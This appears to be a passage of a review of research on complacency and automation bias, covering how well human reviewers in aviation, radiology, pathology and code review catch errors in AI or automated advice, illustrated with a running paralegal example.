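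Research on complacency began with people, such as pilots, who supervise an automated system while doing something else and gradually stop watching it closely. Research on automation bias began with decision aids, which recommend an answer that people may accept without looking for evidence themselves. People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, and an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. The paralegal is complacent if she stops opening forms she has good reason to open, and shows automation bias if she sees an amendment in the file but doesn't read it before approving the assistant's figure.

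Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. Automation bias affects experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found it in experienced radiologists who were given wrong AI suggestions.

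*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a feedback loop that could produce either problem. Each piece of good advice raises a person's trust, so she puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens, she learns that less effort was enough and cuts back further. When the aid is more reliable, the loop runs longer before a failure interrupts it.

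### Monitoring a steady system

The classic experiment is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

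After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The participants who missed failures were therefore able to see them, but had probably turned their attention to steering and fuel.

The constant group included people whose routine was constantly poor, so steadiness seems to reduce monitoring even without much success. Participants in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and part of the research tested whether they noticed a single failure over three sessions. Their monitoring got worse as the system became more reliable, as they gained experience with it, and as the monitoring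 became more mentally demanding. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, adds that performance on the more demanding monitoring tasks kept declining with experience.

The paralegal may check the commercial leases less carefully, because she comes to them after eight months of mostly good results and checking them takes more thought.

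### When less checking is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. Even someone who monitors sensibly will miss some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models based on a similar idea, in which how often people look at a source of information depends on its expected value and the effort of looking.

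The paralegal's habit of skipping unmarked residential forms fits these models, because checking them all would take more time than it saved. To show that someone is complacent, a study has to work out how often a sensible person would check and then find that the participant checks less often. The flight-simulator result does not meet this standard, because people have more reason to watch a routine that changes every ten minutes than a steady one.

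Manzey and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. Instrument readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, so the researchers could record which readings each person had opened. They also knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could tell whether a participant had checked it fully.

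In the first experiment, 56 engineering students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. They still opened more than 90% of the essential ones, so the reduction seems sensible except on the most complex faults. Those took the most work to check, because confirming a diagnosis meant changing a setting and watching the effect, and participants with the most highly automated aid often skipped this step.

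Counting what people open can still overstate how carefully they check. Up to half of the participants followed the aid the first time it gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 18 who did so, 11 had opened every essential reading, even though those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Participants who caught the error had spent longer than usual on the contradictory readings, while those who missed it had not. A log of the pages the paralegal opened would not show her firm whether she had compared them with the form.

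The argument from sensible sampling is also incomplete when the work changes, because the paralegal can't tell that unmarked forms have become riskier without opening some. Suppose she opens one unmarked form in 20 at random. On 1,000 residential leases, this takes about 87 minutes and saves about 24, a net loss of about an hour. But each random check has about a 1% chance of finding an error on the residential leases and a 17% chance on the commercial ones, even though she catches only 60% of the errors there. After switching to commercial leases, she would typically find the first error within about six random checks, or 120 unmarked leases, which would warn her early that her old habit no longer works.

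### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Random checks have a weakness too, because people often overlook rare things even when looking for them. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, in a task modelled on airport baggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one in ten images did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

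One reason is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that people also become less willing to report a target, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Some misses may be slips. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, which removed most of the effect in their task. Later work with more realistic baggage images, however, found that many misses remained.

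The low-prevalence effect differs from complacency because it concerns people who do look. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* also distinguishes complacency from the decline over time in people's ability to spot infrequent signals. A reviewer could suffer from all three at once.

In the worked example, the low-prevalence effect should hardly matter for the residential forms with bad scans, because 30% of them are wrong. But only 1.2% of the unmarked forms are wrong, so the paralegal might well miss errors in a random sample of them. She may do better than someone searching a cluttered image, because a form has only a few fields to compare, but the assumption that she catches 95% of errors is less safe for the unmarked forms.

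The effect suggests that people should get better at finding errors when they move to harder tasks, where errors are no longer rare, if they adjust quickly enough. Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again and feedback was poor. People's standards for reporting a target therefore carried over into the next phase. If standards also carry over when targets go from rare to frequent, a reviewer may begin hard tasks with standards that suited easy ones.

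### How fast people notice that errors have become more common

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that looked for scratches on smartphone screens. In each of 12 scenarios, they first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought the aid had become less reliable.

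The researchers modelled the chance that someone had pressed the button by a given trial as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β × loss))

where loss is the fall in reliability in percentage points. The loss at which this chance reaches 50% is −α ÷ β. After 100 trials, it was 4.59 points if the aid had started at 90% reliability and 2.52 points if it had started at 75%. People who began with the better aid thus needed a larger fall before they reported one.

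This seems to show that early success makes people slower to notice a decline. But the fitted model also gives the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button after each size of fall:

| Fall in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People who started with the less reliable aid also raised many more false alarms, so much of the difference in thresholds could come from how readily people suspected a problem rather than how well they could detect one. Early success appears to have delayed reports of small declines, but by the end it had little effect on reports of larger ones.

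The paralegal faces a much larger change, and she would probably notice it within days if she checked every form, as these participants did. But most of the extra errors are in forms she doesn't open, so she can't learn from them to check more often.

People may also react slowly to changes in reliability that they could have seen. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback while an aid's reliability changed. Their trust depended on how reliable the aid was at the start and did not follow the later changes. In *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron (2019) describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students could let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers. The share of students using the system did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

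### What one failure does

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues measured checking, whereas Riley measured whether people kept using a system, which they can do while checking it more. Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students the life-support task with the most highly automated aid. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. For half the students, it had also been wrong at the beginning. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

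| | 5 correct diagnoses before the final error | 20 correct diagnoses before the final error |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of people who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong advice, compared with 5% of those who had. Among people who worked with the aid for two hours, one early failure raised the share of essential readings they opened from 92.0% to 97.4%. Their trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking more even after that. A reviewer who says she trusts an AI again may therefore still be checking it carefully.

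The experiment gives less support to the idea that people check less after a longer run of success. Twenty correct diagnoses did no more harm than five, and checking did not decline significantly over the two hours. The students may have already come to trust the aid during training, or 20 successes may be too few to have much effect. Manzey and colleagues point out that such habits normally develop over months or years. Bailey and Scerbo did find a decline with experience over three sessions.

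The lasting benefit of one failure is encouraging for trainers, who can cause failures on purpose, but it may not occur in every setting. Visible failures seem to affect programmers who use AI only briefly. The students also had a complete procedure for checking the aid, so they could respond to a failure by following that procedure more carefully. But if the paralegal discovers one overlooked amendment, she might check the bad scans more carefully, which would do little good.

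### A simulation of overreliance in a group

Reviewers also learn how much to check from watching their colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated this with 400 artificial users who each faced 100 tasks. On each task, a user could work alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Users chose according to how valuable each option seemed, with some randomness, then updated their trust in the AI. They learned whether an answer was correct only by verifying it. Accepting an answer unchecked gave them a noisier and overly favourable impression, much as the paralegal counts the errors she misses as successes.

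Baseline overreliance depends on task difficulty and AI quality. Biswas scored overreliance by counting each wrong answer that a user accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly right one as 0.5, then averaging over all tasks. The score rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest with a poor AI. With a good AI, it was 0.16 on the hardest tasks. The direction of this result is unsurprising, because Biswas assumed in the model that on harder tasks the AI errs more, checking takes more effort, and users are worse at recognising wrong answers.

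Feedback between users then amplified overreliance. Biswas added a bonus to the value of accepting an answer unchecked:

bonus = s × share of a user's contacts who accepted unchecked last time

*Social proof* is the tendency to treat what others do as evidence of what is sensible. With a poor AI and hard tasks, raising the strength of social proof from 0 to 0.6 cut the share of answers that users verified from 29% to 0.2% and raised overreliance from 0.30 to 0.52. The change was gradual, so a firm might not notice it. Merely learning from other users' experiences of the AI made users' levels of trust more alike but left overreliance about the same.

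Feedback could also reduce the problem. With s at 0.3, users verified only 4% of answers. Making verification visible as well raised this to 100%, weakening social proof by 40% raised it to 17%, and cutting the effort of checking by three-quarters raised it to only 12%. But the comparison favours visible verification, because Biswas made it more than three times as strong as the opposing social proof. At weaker settings, verification only partly recovered.

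These figures describe artificial users, and Biswas did not fit the model to data from real ones. Each run also kept to one range of difficulty, so the simulation does not test what happens when people form habits on easy tasks and then move to hard ones. It does suggest how the paralegal's habit could spread. New colleagues who see that she never opens a clean scan may start skipping clean commercial leases before they have seen the assistant handle any.

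## Evidence from radiology and pathology

Medical imaging is a good field for testing how reviewers handle an AI's errors, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually settles whether the AI was right, and researchers can grade cases by difficulty. The people who interpret the images, called readers, range from trainees to specialists with decades of practice. Researchers usually include many wrong AI suggestions in these experiments, so the results show what readers do when an AI errs, not how often it errs in a hospital.

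The most important questions for the paralegal's problem are whether readers follow wrong advice more often on difficult cases, and whether experience with a particular AI, separate from experience in medicine, teaches them to spot its errors.

### Wrong suggestions after a run of right ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The researchers simulated the AI and decided which suggestions would be wrong. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

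| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI.

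The opening run also made the system look more accurate than it was. By a standard rule of probability, someone who knows nothing about a system's accuracy and then sees ten correct suggestions in a row should expect about 8% of later ones to be wrong, but 30% were. The paralegal faces a similar jump in the error rate when she moves to commercial leases. However, every radiologist saw the same opening run, so the experiment can't show how much of the result the run caused. Because the researchers chose the errors, knowing where a real mammography AI tends to fail would not have helped either.

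How often readers follow wrong advice varies a lot between experiments. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in only about a third of cases.

### Expertise helps more with false alarms than with misses

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience helped radiologists resist suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. On the researchers' measure of how much these suggestions biased the grades, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2.

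*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a real AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI had raised a false alarm on half the scans. Beforehand, the researchers showed the readers five sample cases in which the AI was right, partly to build trust.

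The three least experienced readers rated the falsely flagged vessels as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 with it, and they recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times instead of 9. Among the three moderately experienced readers, "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance. Among the three most experienced, they stayed at 19.

These results are tentative because each group had only three readers. A reader could also recommend another scan without believing the AI. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up its findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

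Kim and colleagues chose the scans to study false alarms, not missed aneurysms. Many of the readers assumed that the makers had tuned the AI to miss very little, and were not worried about what it might overlook. The experiment did not test this assumption.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how readers handle cancers that an AI misses. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median *sensitivity*, the share of cancers a reader catches, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, despite their long experience.

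Some of that fall may come from a general reluctance to raise the alarm in the second round. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, median *specificity*, the share of healthy cases a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%. Readers who followed the AI's marks would have done worse on these. Alternatively, low suspicion scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram on which the AI's highest score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, and two did with AI.

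Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44) than when they worked without AI (0.47). The change seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, much as students in the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues opened the right readings without taking them in.

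Experience may help more with false alarms partly because the reader knows where to look. An expert can examine the marked vessel and recognise a harmless loop. When the AI misses something, the reader has to search the whole image, and may take the lack of a mark to mean there is nothing to find. The paralegal would have a similar advantage if the assistant reported an amendment that did not exist, because she could look for it in the file.

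A study of trainee radiologists fits this explanation. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 residents 15 invented cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 45% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right. Accuracy barely differed among residents who had finished their training in breast imaging (89% compared with 91%). They did well even when the AI gave a low risk for a malignant case.

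But these cases were written descriptions, so the residents only had to judge what the findings meant, without having to find them in an image. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, which probably made them easier for a trained person to recognise.

Wrong suggestions should be less of a problem with ordinary patients and a real AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents graded 112 consecutive mammography examinations, then reconsidered their grades four weeks later with an AI's output. They changed 9.7% of their grades. After seeing the AI's output, they identified 82% of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, up from 72%. No group reconsidered its grades without AI, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

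### Wrong advice on difficult cases

The clearest breakdown of results by difficulty comes from pathology. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) asked 11 pathologists to tell two types of liver cancer apart on 80 microscope slides. Each pathologist diagnosed every slide twice, once with an AI's estimate and once without, at least two weeks apart. The AI was right 84% of the time, and its errors were real, not planted by the researchers. The researchers used tumour grade as a measure of difficulty. Grade 3 tumour cells typically lack the features that would show which tissue they came from.

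| | Accuracy on grades 1 and 2 | Accuracy on grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 91.7% | 76.0% |
| With AI, when it was right | 98.2% | 94.7% |
| With AI, when it was wrong | 65.4% | 31.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the pathologists' accuracy was 45 points below their unaided level on the hard slides and 26 points below on the others. Kiani and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on the AI more on difficult cases.

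The figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which wrong advice is equally persuasive on all slides but lowers accuracy more on slides that people are less likely to diagnose correctly without it. The odds of a correct diagnosis (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about seven times lower with wrong advice than without AI on grade 3 slides, and about six times lower on the rest. That difference is small, especially since the 31% figure is uncertain (confidence interval 19% to 48%).

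Both comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of the advice, because the unaided figures cover all slides, and the slides the AI got wrong may have been harder for people too. When Kiani and colleagues compared the same slides with and without AI, wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter. It did harm at every level of experience, including among specialists in digestive diseases.

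Older mammography software, called *computer-aided detection* (CAD), marked areas for a reader to examine. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, with and without CAD. The trial had found no significant effect on average. The researchers graded the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill as

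skill = share of cancers caught − share of healthy women recalled for more tests

With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most skilled readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest cancers when they used it, or about two fewer each. Earlier analyses of the same trial showed that CAD marked most of the difficult cancers incorrectly.

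These results suggest that good readers' performance can drop the most on hard cases, because they start with the most unaided skill. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose where to divide the readers and cancers after seeing the results.

Luck could also explain some of the loss if a few readers ranked among the best partly by chance, the same problem as in the tutorial experiment by He and colleagues. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence, because their skill score was not significantly related to the share of cancers that readers caught unaided. Later research gives more reason for caution. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues found that less skilled radiologists seemed to benefit much more from AI when skill and benefit were measured on the same cases, but the link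 was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

Software also tends to miss the cancers that people find hard. Patient Care, a medical news outlet, reported on an early study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in which doctors working unaided found 83% of the cancers that CAD marked and 37% of those it did not. With CAD, their detection rate stayed at 83% for the marked cancers but fell to 30% for the unmarked ones, which they were already more likely to miss.

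A reader's own doubt may be a better guide to when AI will sway them than any outside measure of difficulty. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They worked in pairs, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Without AI, they caught 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. The original screening radiologists had caught 61% and cleared 98%. This difference is in the direction expected from the low-prevalence effect, since cancer is rare in ordinary screening. With AI, the radiologists in the study caught 75% and cleared 86%, which moved them towards the AI's higher threshold for flagging cancer.

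According to the paper's counts, readers wrongly dropped their suspicion after seeing the AI's output in 54 of 416 readings (13%) of mammograms they had flagged with the middle grade of suspicion. For mammograms they had flagged with one of the two highest grades, they did so in 3 of 156 readings (2%). Some of these changes may have come from reading the images a second time.

The counts reported by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues don't support their claim that AI also misled the radiologists more often when the signs of cancer were subtle. The radiologists changed their minds more often about distorted tissue, a subtle sign, than about calcium deposits, a clearer one, but most of the changes about distorted tissue were correct. Wrong changes made up 10 of 202 readings with distorted tissue and 12 of 215 with calcium deposits. The figures on cancer size are better evidence that difficulty matters.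 Without AI, the radiologists caught 134 of the smaller invasive cancers and 134 of the larger ones. With AI, they caught 15 fewer of the smaller cancers and 6 fewer of the larger ones.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found no significant difference between malignant, intermediate and benign cases in how often the AI's wrong estimates misled residents. With only five cases of each kind, they could easily have missed a real difference. Overall, wrong AI advice probably leads to more errors on difficult cases, but it is less clear that readers trust the AI more on those cases.

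### Learning the errors of a particular AI

A radiologist with 20 years' practice can recognise many AI errors by reading the image well. In the terms of the worked example, this makes her check more powerful, but it doesn't mean she knows where a particular AI tends to fail.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied 20 readers who had already used CAD in the British trial. Their training for the trial had covered how often CAD marked an image and which kinds of case tended to cause inappropriate marks. The researchers then gave them 60 new cases with CAD's output, including 30 cancers. CAD had missed 20 of the cancers (67%), compared with about 30% in the trial. The researchers kept the new cases as similar to the old ones as they could, so that the readers would not notice that CAD had become less reliable.

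The readers caught 52% of the cancers. Another 19 readers, who saw the same images without CAD, caught significantly more. The gap was largest for the cancers that CAD had missed.

This is one of the closest parallels to the paralegal's situation. The readers knew the tool and had learned about its false alarms, but they still did worse when it missed more cancers. The experiment does not show whether experience with CAD helped, because nobody in the group that used it was new to the tool. Familiarity could have made them more careful than beginners, or more trusting. Alberdi and colleagues also did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the gap may be due to differences in skill.

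In a study by Yu and colleagues, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. Some did better with the AI and others did worse, but neither years of practice, specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would benefit. The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its estimate was within 20 percentage points of the truth, the radiologists' average error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points.

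This is consistent with the evidence that inexperienced readers are easier to mislead. Someone who follows an AI closely gains more when it is right and loses more when it is wrong, and these effects can cancel out. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced readers caught 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. A single score for overall benefit would not show how much they depended on the AI.

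The results also don't show whether people learn the errors of a particular AI. Yu and colleagues asked whether radiologists had used AI tools, not how long they had used this one. They showed every radiologist examples of its predictions before the experiment, which may have reduced any advantage from earlier experience. Because they randomised the order of the conditions, they could not test whether radiologists used the AI better as they saw more cases.

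Results from clinical use are more reassuring about AI support as a whole. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). If the AI's misses had caused readers to overlook many more cancers than its marks helped them find, that rate should have risen. These figures do not show whether readers became better at catching the AI's misses over time.

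Working with AI might weaken the skill that people need to check it. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period could explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, doctors could become less able to notice what an AI misses even as they grow more familiar with it.

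As with the commercial leases, feedback on missed errors comes late or not at all. A cancer that both the AI and the reader miss may not be found for a year or two. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess call for research on how radiologists' use of AI changes in real practice as they gain experience with it. Hospitals could start by matching their records of AI scores and readers' decisions with later diagnoses. They could then see whether readers overruled more of the same AI's misses in their third year with it than in their first, and whether any improvement extended to the cancers hardest to see.

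## Evidence from reviewing AI-written code and the work of AI agents

Programmers often get feedback much sooner than radiologists, because a test can run code on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer in seconds. This should make code a good setting for learning where an AI errs. But a test reveals only the errors its inputs trigger. The others are silent errors, which a reviewer has to find without warning.

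### Silent and visible defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds directly. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function, which the participant submitted once it had passed some automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

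The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was correct. In each round of three tasks, one function was correct, one had a silent defect that the checks missed, and one had a visible defect that made the checks fail and was pointed out in a comment. Participants readily noticed the visible defects. They fixed the silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second.

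Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before the second round. One participant, who had failed a task that had seemed fine, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. Either this kind of suspicion or practice could explain much of the improvement. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round (91% of tasks, compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect more often (54%, up from 31%).

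The results varied much more between tasks than between rounds:

| Task | Silent defect | People who fixed it | Average confidence (out of 5) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges back-to-back classes too | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
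| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

With about 12 people per defect, the individual rates are uncertain, but the gap between 8% and 75% is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Participants spent longer on the class times than on the charges but found far fewer of the errors in them.

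Dissanayake and colleagues did not order the tasks by difficulty. The defect in the class times came from a single comparison that used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". People may have missed it because it was hard to see, even if the task was no harder than the others. The experiment therefore shows that some silent errors are much harder to catch than others, but not that people catch fewer as tasks get harder.

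Two of the defects were almost the same mistake. On both the machines and the waiting list, the agent kept the first entry it came to and ignored the times. As many as 11 people could have met one of these defects in the first round and the other in the second, which would have let them apply what they learned from the first. But the published success rates for each task combine both rounds, so they don't show whether the lesson carried over.

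### Where reviewers stopped

The function for totaling members' charges was supposed to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well, so it would return $50 instead of zero for a member who had paid $50 and received a $50 refund.

Rerunning the task's example might not expose this defect, and testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, might not either. The reviewer has to try a refund or read the line that handles refunds, see that the result is wrong, and correct it.

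Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in all 71 tasks with a silent defect:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
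| Fixed the defect after examining the right risk | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in some other way | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. Most of these people did some checking, but not for any particular problem. Some asked the agent to check its own work, so they did not have to decide what might be wrong.

Reviewers with a good mental model of the agent's errors would have known where to look. A reviewer who knew nothing about the agent would also have tried a refund if they had tested every requirement in the task description. Testing every requirement might carry over to harder tasks better than remembering past errors, since it does not depend on the agent failing in the same way. But it takes longer as the number of requirements grows, and it can miss errors that appear only when two requirements interact.

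### Skill, confidence and recent failures

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The benefit of programming skill resembles the evidence from mammography that expertise in the work itself helps people resist wrong advice. However, only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, and participants rated their own skill. The researchers also planted the defects, so knowing where real coding agents tend to fail might not have helped.

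Participants were confident whether or not they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. Seeing their results before the second round did not significantly change this. If an organisation had sought a second opinion only when its reviewers were unsure, most of these errors would have got through.

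People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, but only compared with their own usual rating. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People also spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes). Some of that difference must come from the work of fixing the defect, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have doubled anyone's success.

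A visible failure may also make people check more carefully for a while. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

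This suggests that a single success can undo the benefit of a failure, whereas students in the life-support experiment kept checking more for much longer. But the 1 in 11 (9%) comes from only six people. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, so if the effect of the failure had just worn off, these six should have returned to about that level. Some of the fall to 9% is therefore probably due to chance or to who the six people were. The 50% success rate straight after a failure is only a modest improvement on 39%.

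### Larger and more complex changes

Programmers usually propose changes to shared code in a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before merging it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether complexity affects these reviews. The researchers asked 385 people to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which participants could accept or reject. They varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI.

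Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect, and complexity did not clearly matter more for revisions with that label.

This is more direct evidence about difficulty than *Looks Fine to Me* provides, because the researchers set the complexity instead of inferring it from people's performance. It also agrees with the finding by Zhou and colleagues that people reject too few wrong answers to hard questions. It does not show whether reviewers could not find the errors or thought the extra effort was not worthwhile. No one learned from simple code before moving to complex code, so the result shows how well reviewers catch errors but not whether their mental model of the AI transfers.

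Records of real pull requests don't yet settle how size affects review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that earlier studies disagree about whether AI-written pull requests are larger than human ones and whether reviewers accept them more often. Many of those studies used the same dataset but reached opposite conclusions, depending on which agents and projects they included. Acceptance rates would be weak evidence in any case, because a reviewer who accepts more changes may be missing more errors or seeing better code.

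### What reviewers expect AI-written code to get wrong

Reviewers often have expectations about how AI goes wrong before they read any of the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied how these expectations affect what reviewers look at. They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. In two of the files, a label marked certain passages as written by an AI tool and gave the prompt behind them.

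People had written all the original code, and the researchers then inserted some faults. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one. Any consistent difference in how participants read a passage therefore came from the label rather than the code.

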